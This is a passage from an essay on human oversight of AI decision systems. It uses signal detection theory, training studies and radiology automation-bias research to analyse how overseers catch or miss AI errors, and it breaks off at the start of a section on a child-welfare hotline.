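*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a monitor that alerts users to potentially unfair outputs so that they can check them. But Langer, Lazar and Baum ask whether such a tool has succeeded if it detects only one type of unfairness, so someone still has to know which types it misses.

### A competence profile for a benefits tool

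Suppose a public authority uses a system that recommends whether to grant disability benefits. Part of its profile might look like this:

| Possible failure | Where an overseer could see it | What she must know |
|---|---|---|
| Medical reports stop loading, and the system assesses claims on the application form alone | A document count of zero, and unusually similar scores | What normal output looks like, how to stop the system and whom to tell |
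| A self-employed person applies, but the provider tested the system only on employees | The employment status on the form | The limits in the instructions for use |
| The system treats a claimant as able to walk although her condition comes and goes | The medical report, which describes good and bad days | The legal test for the benefit, and enough medicine to follow the report |
| The system rejects people with mental illness more often than others who are equally entitled | Figures for several hundred claims | Statistics, equality law and what entitlement depends on |

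The authority doesn't need to find all of this knowledge in one person, and is unlikely to. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that organisations typically give the role either to domain experts, who can judge whether outputs are accurate, or to oversight experts trained to detect AI failures. In this profile, a benefits lawyer would be the natural choice to review the claimant whose condition comes and goes, and an oversight expert would be better placed to catch the missing reports. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, in which someone follows combined results over days or weeks. A caseworker who sees eight claims a day can't reasonably be responsible for catching the pattern in the last row.

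### Sensitivity and the response criterion

The profile describes what an overseer must know, but a person with the right knowledge may still let errors through because she challenges an output only when she is nearly certain it is wrong. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, which was developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, to overseers. The paper treats errors as the signal and counts unfair outputs as errors, as well as inaccurate ones. It distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, which is her tendency to report an error given the evidence she perceives.

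In the theory, each output gives the overseer some impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong outputs look worse on average, but some look fine, and some right outputs look odd. In the simplest version, the impressions from right and wrong outputs form two bell curves with the same spread. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero, the overseer can't tell wrong outputs from right ones. The response criterion, written c, is the point beyond which she challenges an output, measured from halfway between the two centres. A higher c means she needs more evidence of error.

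Two rates follow from these numbers:

- catch rate, the share of wrong outputs she challenges = Φ(d′/2 − c)
- false-challenge rate, the share of right outputs she challenges = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. The centre for wrong outputs is d′/2 above the midpoint and the centre for right outputs is d′/2 below it, so the formulas differ only in the sign of d′/2.

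Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The values of d′ and c below are invented for illustration.

| Overseer | d′ | c | Errors caught (of 50) | Right outputs challenged (of 950) | All challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generalist | 1 | 1 | 15 | 63 | 79 |
| The same generalist, made more suspicious | 1 | 0.5 | 25 | 151 | 176 |
| Domain expert | 2.5 | 0.5 | 39 | 38 | 77 |

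(The totals come from unrounded figures.)

Warning the untrained generalist that the system makes mistakes might turn her into the suspicious generalist. She then catches ten more errors but also challenges 87 more correct outputs, because she has only become more willing to object. The expert is exactly as willing to object as the suspicious generalist, but catches more errors and wrongly challenges about a quarter as many outputs.

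The generalist could also catch 39 errors if her criterion were lowered further, but she would then wrongly challenge about 380 correct outputs. If each challenge only means that a colleague opens the file, the wrong challenges waste time. If she can change the result herself, her changes could leave many of those 380 people worse off.

### Why override rates mislead

Many deployers will be able to count how often their overseers override the system, but this rate doesn't show whether the overrides are justified. If every challenge in the example leads to an override, the untrained generalist overrides 7.9% of outputs and the expert 7.7%, so an auditor who saw only those rates would think the two equally good. But about half of the expert's overrides correct a real error, compared with one in five of the untrained generalist's. The suspicious generalist has by far the highest override rate,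 but only one in seven of her overrides is justified.

A very low override rate is still worth investigating, because an overseer who never overrides a system known to make errors isn't catching them. But the rate can't show whether the overrides are correct. The EDPS describes effective oversight as involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and replacing a correct result with a wrong one has the opposite effect.

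Overall accuracy is no better as a measure. Someone who accepts all 1,000 outputs without reading them is right 950 times. The expert, who accepts 912 right outputs and catches 39 wrong ones, is right about 951 times. By this measure she is barely better than having no overseer, although she has protected 39 people from an error. Overall accuracy counts a missed error and a wrong challenge as equally bad, but in high-risk uses they often aren't.

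The catch rate alone is also misleading, because a person could catch every error by challenging every output. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes the same criticism of vigilance research, which has traditionally measured how people's detection of signals declines over a long watch. The detection rate can fall because people become less able to tell signals from noise (lower sensitivity) or because they need more evidence before they report a signal (a stricter criterion).

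A deployer therefore needs both rates to calculate d′, which is z(catch rate) − z(false-challenge rate), and c, which is minus half the sum of the same two values, where z is the inverse of Φ. Measuring the rates requires cases for which the deployer knows the right answer, and a log of overrides doesn't normally contain those answers. Anyone who compares published figures should check what the researchers counted as a hit. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means accepting correct AI advice, so a positive c indicates reluctance to accept the advice, whereas in the table above it indicates reluctance to challenge it.

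### How suspicious an overseer should be

Under the theory, the best criterion depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. The example has 19 right outputs for every wrong one. If a missed error is k times as bad as a wrong challenge, the criterion that minimises the total harm is c = ln(19/k)/d′, where ln is the natural logarithm.

If a missed error and a wrong challenge are equally harmful (k = 1), the generalist's best criterion is about 2.9, so she should accept nearly everything and would catch fewer than one of the 50 errors. If a missed error is ten times as harmful (k = 10), her best criterion is about 0.64, which gives 22 catches and 120 wrong challenges. Counting each wrong challenge as one unit of harm, she then causes or allows about 399 units. The expert in the table causes or allows about 151, even though her criterion isn't quite the best one for her.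 Even if a deployer tells the generalist exactly how suspicious to be, she will still do much worse than the expert, because that advice changes only her criterion, c.

### What the model leaves out

Training and expertise may each affect both suspicion and sensitivity, although the table's numbers rest on the assumption that training changes only suspicion and expertise only sensitivity. Training on a system's known weak points can raise d′, because people learn where to look. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, found that half an hour of training on the typical flaws of AI-generated images raised the accuracy of 32 analysts by 9 percentage points, from 72%, mainly because the analysts mistook fewer real images for fakes. Greater suspicion would have led them to make this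 mistake more often, but the figures don't rule out that reduced suspicion explains part of the gain. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), the interdisciplinary work on which the EDPS drew, however, calls the positive effects of training inconsistent.

Expertise can shift c in either direction. An expert may challenge the system more readily because she trusts her own judgment, or less readily because its record is better than hers. In the heart-sound experiment, participants' confidence in their own unaided diagnoses fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the system's advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt themselves first.

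A person's d′ also varies with the type of error. The Dublin recruiter may be very good at spotting errors in Irish CVs and very bad at spotting them in French ones, but her average will look respectable if most applicants are Irish. The deployer should estimate d′ separately for the main errors in its competence profile. The display also affects d′, so each estimate applies to a person using a particular interface. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which participants checked information that AI had extracted, and uses signal detection theory to explain how the way that information is presented affects error detection.

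The smooth bell curves are also a simplification. The Lyon candidate's record contains close to conclusive evidence of error for someone who knows what a *licence de droit* is, and none for someone who has never heard of one. The formulas describe averages over many outputs, including some all-or-nothing cases like hers. They also assume that the overseer looks at every output. If nobody opens the file of candidate number 140, the catch rate for her error is zero, however high the recruiter's d′.

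## What AI training changes in an overseer's judgment

A deployer that wants better overseers will often start with a training course, because it can arrange one faster than it can hire a specialist. A course is more useful if it raises an overseer's sensitivity (d′) than if it only shifts her response criterion (c). Researchers have tested several kinds of training, but mostly on students, online volunteers or doctors reading fictitious cases, and seldom on people who oversee a high-risk system at work.

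### Doctors who had taken an AI course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether wrong advice misleads doctors who have studied AI. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual medical references.

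The researchers gave 22 of the physicians unaltered ChatGPT recommendations. For the other 22, they put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three assessors, who did not know which group a physician belonged to, then graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Using ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of participants in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

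These averages understate the damage, because half of the cases in the flawed group contained no planted error. If that group also got 90.5% of its sound cases right, it got only about 62% of the flawed ones right. The physicians still reached the correct diagnosis in many cases where the advice was wrong, although some may have done so because they never read the advice.

The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Participants lost 14 points when the advice was flawed. If physicians without the course would have lost 25 points, the course removed almost half the harm. If they would also have lost 14, it made no difference, and if they would have lost only eight, it made physicians too trusting.

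The trial's participants had medical qualifications and 20 hours of AI training, but wrong advice still made their diagnoses worse. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a doctor with a degree and a course certificate will catch the system's errors. But it shouldn't expect diagnoses to worsen as much in practice, since few hospitals would buy a product that was wrong in half of all cases.

### Objecting more often without judging better

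An intervention can change how often people override an AI's advice without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an example from an experiment on displays, not training. The AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those.

Participants overrode 43.8% of wrong advice and 32.2% of right advice with one display, and 35.4% and 22.6% with another. These rates give a d′ of about 0.31 for the first display and 0.38 for the second, so participants were almost equally bad at telling right advice from wrong with both. But c rose from 0.31 to 0.56, so the main difference was that they overrode advice less readily with the second display.

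A warning about automation bias could likewise change little except c. *Black Box Warning* quotes the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to process all the information they have. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues trained some participants in a simulated flight task to recognise this bias and the mistakes it causes. The training reduced how often people followed a wrong automated instruction that other instruments contradicted, but not how often they missed problems that the automation had failed to report.

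The second result matters more for the candidate from Lyon. The tool never flagged her file, number 140, so a warning to be careful with its recommendations would not have prompted the recruiter to open it. The first result is encouraging, but it could also mean that people became more suspicious of every instruction.

*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, by Chiang and Yin, examines whether short machine-learning lessons change how far people without a technical background follow a model. An overall change in this reliance does not show that people judge better.

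A newer school experiment comes closer to measuring discrimination. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French middle school. Seventy-six of them had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, with practice in checking answers and improving prompts. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but three of the six prompts left out important information, which made a vague or incomplete answer likely.

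Pupils who took the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group, while the two groups accepted good prompts about equally often. After accepting a poor prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the control group. The workshop pupils' final answers were also slightly better, scoring 11.4 points out of 20 against 10.3.

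The evidence is mixed on whether the workshop helped pupils tell good from poor. Their d′ for telling good prompts from poor ones was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.15). But when they judged whether the chatbot's answer was correct, the workshop group distinguished more clearly between answers to good prompts and those to poor ones. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly strengthened the link between noticing a problem and acting on it.

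The researchers put whole classes, not individual pupils, into each group, so the groups may have differed in unmeasured ways. The workshop also did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, which is much of what an overseer does. Clerc and colleagues also cite a less hopeful experiment, in which Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a short-term AI literacy intervention did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

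### Learning how a particular system fails

Telling people that a system can fail may have less effect than letting them see it fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), a small laboratory experiment with a simulated industrial process and an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked its recommendations more thoroughly. They still did not check everything they needed to, and the researchers concluded that such training reduces but does not eliminate the risk of following a wrong recommendation.

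Someone who checks the aid's diagnosis gathers evidence that can confirm or refute it, whereas someone who generally distrusts the aid may reject a correct diagnosis without looking. More checking can therefore raise d′ if the evidence is available and the person understands it. The experiment supports this explanation only in part, because it measured checking more directly than discrimination.

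Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave people more precise information. They recruited 225 people online to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone. Others saw answers from an AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate. A third group saw the same answers and, for certain kinds of item, was also told how well the AI did on that kind, for example that it was right only 20% of the time. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five items in one weak category and one of five in the other.

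The statement about the AI's weakness helped most clearly with two species of woodpecker that the AI often confused. People who saw only the AI's answers did significantly worse on these birds than people with no AI, so the answers had led them away from judgments they could have made themselves. People who also saw the statement did significantly better than those who saw only the answers. Here the information did improve discrimination, because people knew when to disregard the AI and could tell the birds apart once they looked.

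The statements did not significantly improve accuracy on the fake reviews they described. Unaided participants had judged only 56% of reviews correctly, little better than chance. When the statement put the AI's accuracy at 20%, participants could have been right four times out of five by choosing the opposite answer, but they didn't do so consistently. Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know whether to override an answer even when they knew it was probably wrong. With the satellite images, which unaided people already judged correctly about 90% of the time, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

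Across the whole experiment, the group with statements did significantly better than the group without AI on the review and bird tasks, but not significantly better than the group that saw only the AI's answers. Some of the improvement came from following the AI more often on ordinary items, where it was usually right. Participants' ratings of their trust in the AI did not change significantly. A deployer that surveyed its overseers' trust after such training could therefore conclude that the training had no effect, even if the overseers had begun to catch more errors.

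For the Dublin recruiter, the equivalent statement might be that the ranking tool misreads four in ten French degrees. This is far more useful to her than a warning that AI can be biased, because she now knows which files to open. System-specific training makes the best use of domain expertise but cannot replace it. Unless she knows what a *licence* is, looks it up or asks the colleague who recruited in France, she is in the same position as the people judging reviews.

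It also matters which details about a model people are given. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) tested tutorials based on a model that detects fake reviews. Participants found the tutorials useful but could not understand why particular features pointed to a real or a fake review. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), people followed a wrong recommendation even though they could usually do the task unaided, had information showing that the system's confidence was very low, and had the expertise to understand that information. The paper recommends giving people selected, relevant information about a system rather than a large amount of it.

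Information shown with each case can help people who have already taken a course. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, again with deliberate errors in three of six recommendations. About half the physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three other language models supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

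The trial gave physicians the benchmark figure and the traffic lights together, so it does not show which helped. The traffic lights seem the more likely cause, since a doctor cannot tell from a single overall figure which of six recommendations is wrong. If so, the physicians did better partly because other models had evaluated the advice for them, and they would not necessarily catch more errors on a system without the lights.

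### Knowing when to doubt oneself

An overseer who doesn't know a field can still do well if she realises this and asks someone who does. That requires an accurate view of her own judgment, which AI literacy does not seem to guarantee.

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from an American law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. Participants got about 13 right on average, about three more than people who had attempted the same problems without AI in an earlier study, but they thought they had got about 17 right. Those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately.

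The researchers found the same pattern in a second study with 452 people. Participants could earn extra money for judging their performance accurately, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, so carelessness is a less likely explanation. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggested in HIIT's account of the work that AI literacy may be too technical to help people interact well with AI.

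Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy with a questionnaire and did not give anyone a course, so their results do not show that AI courses make people overconfident. People who rate their knowledge of AI generously may also rate their test answers generously. A test of actual knowledge could produce different results. Researchers at Monash University developed one for generative AI, and The Debrief, a news site, reported that only students with high scores on it succeeded at complex data analysis with AI support. That finding is also a correlation, and abler students may do better at both the test and the analysis.

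Training can also raise a literacy score without improving the ability a deployer cares about. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who took a role-playing course scored 55.2 on AI literacy overall, against 51.4 in the control group. They scored higher on understanding AI concepts, for instance, but on recognising when an AI was trying to persuade them, the groups scored 5.5 and 5.4, a difference well within what chance could produce.

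Medical students have similar trouble telling whether AI has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then asked them to rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. The chatbot made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated its influence higher than did students whose accuracy was unchanged. They had noticed that the chatbot changed their minds, but apparently not whether their answers had improved. Every student heard the lecture, so the exercise does not show what they would have done without it.

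An overseer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to when to ask an expert. An English-speaking recruiter who reads the French word *licence* may think of a permit, just as the tool did, and feel no uncertainty. She would be more likely to look up a word she had never seen. A rule that she must send every French qualification to a named colleague would work in both cases, because it does not depend on her noticing that she might be wrong.

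### The case for generic training

Generic training is easier to provide than system-specific training, because an organisation can give the same short workshop to everyone who oversees any of its systems instead of preparing new training for each tool. Pupils who attended the two-hour workshop that Clerc and colleagues tested asked follow-up questions about twice as often after a poor prompt. Small employers in particular may have no other training ready when they first buy a system.

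AI training can also help where the evidence of an error is easy to understand. If the tool records that a candidate left a job in 2015 and her CV gives 2025, any recruiter who compares the two can see the mistake without knowing the industry. A course that gets recruiters into the habit of comparing raises their d′ for such errors, even though it teaches them nothing about recruitment. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes a related case for education, since many users do not know that a language model's explanation of its own answer can be unfaithful or inconsistent, and a course can teach them this.

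Some writers also see support for AI training in a comparison between medical trials. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that AI-trained physicians in Pakistan scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, had run a similar trial with 50 physicians not selected for AI training. Those physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without one, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also refers to recent work suggesting that language models may help doctors more when combined with AI literacy training.

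This comparison is weak evidence. The Pakistani physicians without a language model scored more than 30 points lower than their counterparts in the other trial, so they had much more to gain from good advice. In the Pakistani trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Participants could therefore have improved a great deal by following the model more often, which would hurt them when it was wrong.

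These experiments did not directly test whether generic training teaches people when to seek expert help, though it plausibly does, because the pupils put their follow-up questions to the chatbot and not to a teacher. A course can tell overseers to ask for help with cases they don't understand, but they may not recognise those cases, since participants in the other studies were poor judges of their own performance.

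Generic training is therefore a useful foundation. It gives overseers the AI literacy that Recital 91 expects and may make them check more, but the evidence does not justify treating it as proof that they can recognise a substantive error.

### What to put in an overseer's course

The generic part of a course can be short. It should explain that a fluent answer or a precise score can be wrong, what automation bias looks like in ordinary work, and why an overseer's confidence is a poor guide to whether she has judged a case correctly. It should also teach overseers to form their own view before they look at the system's output. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion when they saw it first. The deployer can make this habit easier to keep by hiding the output until the overseer has recorded her view.

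Most of the remaining time should go to the particular system. The provider's instructions for use are a natural starting point, but the deployer has to put them into terms an overseer can use. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* asks what an accuracy of 85% on a well-known benchmark would mean to an everyday user, and a recruiter might ask the same about a CV tool. She would know what to check if she were told that the tool misreads four in ten French degrees.

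Cabrera and colleagues kept their descriptions short, limited them to common or serious failures, and tried to give people something they could act on. A deployer should do the same. An overseer who is warned about every known weakness is unlikely to remember the most important ones, even if a full list might help protect the organisation later.

Overseers should also practise on real or realistic outputs, some right and some wrong, and learn the correct answer after each one. *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju) notes that it is hard to judge how far to trust a particular piece of AI advice, especially without feedback on the system's performance. The exercise should include right outputs because people who see only errors can score perfectly by objecting to everything. The half-hour session on flaws in AI-generated images,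 which made intelligence analysts more accurate, suggests that even brief teaching can help when it shows people what the errors look like.

For the Dublin company, the two parts of the course might divide as follows:

| | Generic part | Part specific to the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | A confident output can be wrong | The tool misreads French degrees and undervalues work in family businesses |
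| Checking | Form a view before looking at the output | Compare the extracted record with the CV whenever a degree is foreign |
| Practice | Discuss examples from several systems | Judge forty processed CVs, some of them wrong, with the answer after each |
| Asking for help | Feeling sure is not a reason to skip a check | Send every French qualification to the colleague who recruited in France |
| Acting | An overseer may disagree with a system | How to change a ranking in this tool, and how to stop it |

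The evidence for these recommendations varies in strength. Cabrera's woodpecker results are good evidence that people can use a precise description of a failure when they can judge the item themselves. The case for practising on a mixture of right and wrong outputs rests more on Bahner's experiment and signal detection theory than on trials with working overseers. A trial that directly compared generic and system-specific training, with an untrained group and planted errors, would be more informative than any study described here.

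Until researchers compare different lengths of training, a deployer has no sound basis for setting a minimum number of hours. Two hours changed how French pupils used a chatbot, but wrong advice still misled some physicians who had received 20 hours. The company in Dublin would learn more from the forty CVs than from counting hours. If its recruiter still passes the French ones after the course, she needs help from a colleague who knows French degrees rather than more training on how AI works.

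## What domain expertise changes in an overseer's judgment

The colleague who recruited in France can catch the misread degree, but he might miss it when he can see the tool's ranking. Most of the evidence comes from radiology, where researchers can plant errors in the advice given to image readers and compare readers with different amounts of experience. It suggests that expertise helps most when the expert can see a fact that the system has missed or misread. It helps much less when the expert weighs the same evidence as the system or shares its biases. Experts also sometimes replace correct outputs with wrong ones.

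### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. They used BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the other 40 wrong on purpose.

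| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system's suggestions were correct, the three groups did about equally well. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on those cases would see almost no difference between the inexperienced and the very experienced. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still gave a wrong rating more than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was, which can lead to unnecessary tests.

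*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that no real AI system produced these suggestions. The researchers also acknowledged that they had not compared the results with readings done without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. So the veterans may have been better at resisting the wrong suggestions, or just better at reading those mammograms.

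*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a small study in which nine readers assessed brain scans from 20 cases with and without AI. In some cases the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with it. Among moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. The least and most experienced readers did equally well on these scans without AI, so experience seems to have protected readers from being misled by the AI's false marks. But each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers.

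*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a similar test with a newer kind of AI. It compared early-stage radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) with advanced residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Misleading estimates nearly halved the early residents' accuracy on malignant cases, while the advanced residents' accuracy held steady. Perhaps one rotation in the right field gives enough expertise for a task this narrow, though the advanced residents also had more experience overall.

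Even when the AI was right, the early residents put only 44.0% of malignant cases in the correct BI-RADS category, although they chose the correct next step for the patient in 92.0%. They could act well on good advice without being able to classify the image themselves, so a supervisor who looked only at their decisions might have thought them competent.

Experts can also fail to use what they know because the system gives them no reason to look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study in which the median reader's cancer detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that nothing was there. The radiologists looked at the cancers less often and more briefly. Likewise, the colleague who recruited in France might never open file number 140.

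It is not clear whether current systems make automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that the fluent, assured language of generative models increases it, but the review found no study that tested this directly. Flawed ChatGPT recommendations did mislead the physicians in Pakistan, who had been trained in AI.

### Why years of experience predict so little

These results seem to conflict with a larger study. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed how 140 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI. Some became more accurate with AI and others less accurate. Neither years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology nor previous use of AI tools predicted who would benefit.

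The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Yu and colleagues compared the groups across all of the AI's predictions, most of which were nearly right. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the reference answer in 176,130 assessments and more than 80 points away in only 371. Nearly correct predictions reduced the radiologists' own error by 0.7 points on average, whereas the very bad ones increased it by 16.8. Experience could protect radiologists against those few bad predictions without visibly changing their average.

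The study also compared radiologists only with one another. The researchers divided them at the median of six years' experience, so even the less experienced half were qualified to read the images. The result is a reason to doubt that a radiologist with 20 years' experience will use AI better than one with five, but it doesn't support appointing an administrator to oversee the AI instead of a radiologist.

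Yu and colleagues found that weaker radiologists did not consistently gain the most from AI. Researchers can easily get this wrong if they measure skill and improvement on the same cases, because someone who happens to do badly the first time will probably do better the second time, with or without AI. When Yu and colleagues measured both on the same cases as a check, they found a strong link between lower skill and greater improvement, but the link was no longer significant when they measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another.

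However, radiologists who were more accurate without AI were generally also more accurate with it. This matters more to a deployer than which radiologists improve with AI, because a mediocre radiologist can improve a great deal and still be less accurate than an excellent one who doesn't improve. The deployer needs to know how good someone is at the task, and years of experience are only a rough guide to that.

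Reviews of other kinds of imaging report similarly mixed results. In *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, junior doctors using AI did worse than senior ones, but the difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for the type of scan. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a review of three-dimensional mammography, found that AI did not significantly improve the performance of junior or senior radiologists.

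### When experts override correct outputs

An expert can do harm by rejecting a correct output. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave 227 radiologists chest X-rays with and without the predictions of an image classifier. The classifier dates from 2019, but it was already more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured by agreement with the pooled judgment of five experienced chest specialists. Yu and colleagues used data from the same project, so the two studies are not independent.

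The radiologists had read about the classifier's record and seen its output for 50 example patients. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates closer to the AI's but on average made them no more accurate. Most would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI's predictions. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI gave a disease a very low probability and reduced it when the AI gave an intermediate one. They also reduced accuracy in cases where the radiologists, without AI, had been confident that the patient did not have the disease.

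Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a person combines her own evidence with the AI's. It uses odds, meaning the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent. In simplified form:

log(final odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(L)

Her own odds are the odds she would give without AI. L is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is if the patient has the disease than if he doesn't, given what she has already seen. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have b = d = 1. (This d is a weight and is unrelated to d′.) The radiologists' d was close to 1, but their b was lower, so they gave the AI too little weight.

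As an invented example, suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia (odds of 0.25), and the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio L of 8. Her final odds should be 0.25 × 8 = 2, or a 67% chance. If she underweights the prediction, with a b of 0.5, her final odds are 0.25 × 8^0.5, about 0.71, or a 41% chance. If she orders a follow-up only above 50%, she won't order one, though the prediction should have led her to.

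The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. If a faint shadow has already worried a radiologist, a prediction based on the same shadow adds little new information, and she may count the shadow twice. This may explain why the AI made some diagnoses worse. Giving the AI too little weight does not explain it, since a person who adjusts too little still moves in the right direction.

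Clinical history did help the radiologists. Their average error fell by 4% when they also had the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and notes from the treating doctor, none of which the AI had seen. The gain was modest, but having information the AI lacks is a better reason to overrule an AI that is usually right than taking a second look at the same image.

The results from Dratsch and colleagues indicate how wrong overrides do more harm as a system improves. Radiologists gave a wrong rating about a fifth of the time even when the system's suggestion was right. The table applies each group's rates to 1,000 mammograms, first with a system that is wrong in 30% of cases, as in the experiment, and then with one that is wrong in 5%.

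| Radiologists | Corrected, of 300 wrong suggestions | Replaced with a wrong rating, of 700 right ones | Corrected, of 50 wrong suggestions | Replaced with a wrong rating, of 950 right ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 59 | 142 | 10 | 193 |
| Moderately experienced | 74 | 131 | 12 | 178 |
| Very experienced | 137 | 124 | 23 | 168 |

When the AI gets 30% of ratings wrong, only the very experienced radiologists correct more ratings than they change from right to wrong. When it gets 5% wrong, even they change about seven right ratings to wrong for each one they correct.

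These figures probably exaggerate the problem. People would probably trust a system more if it were seldom wrong, and a rating one category away from the right one may make no difference to the patient. A missed cancer is also far worse than an unnecessary follow-up, so 23 corrections could do more good than 23 mistakes do harm. But signal detection theory predicts a problem in the same direction, because the best threshold for overruling a system rises as its errors become rarer. An expert who was right to overrule an early version freely may need stronger reasons to overrule a more accurate successor.

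### A hotline whose staff corrected wrong scores

The best evidence that experts can catch a tool's errors in real work comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county introduced a statistical tool that gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault caused the tool to use some wrong data, so some scores were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined how staff responded.

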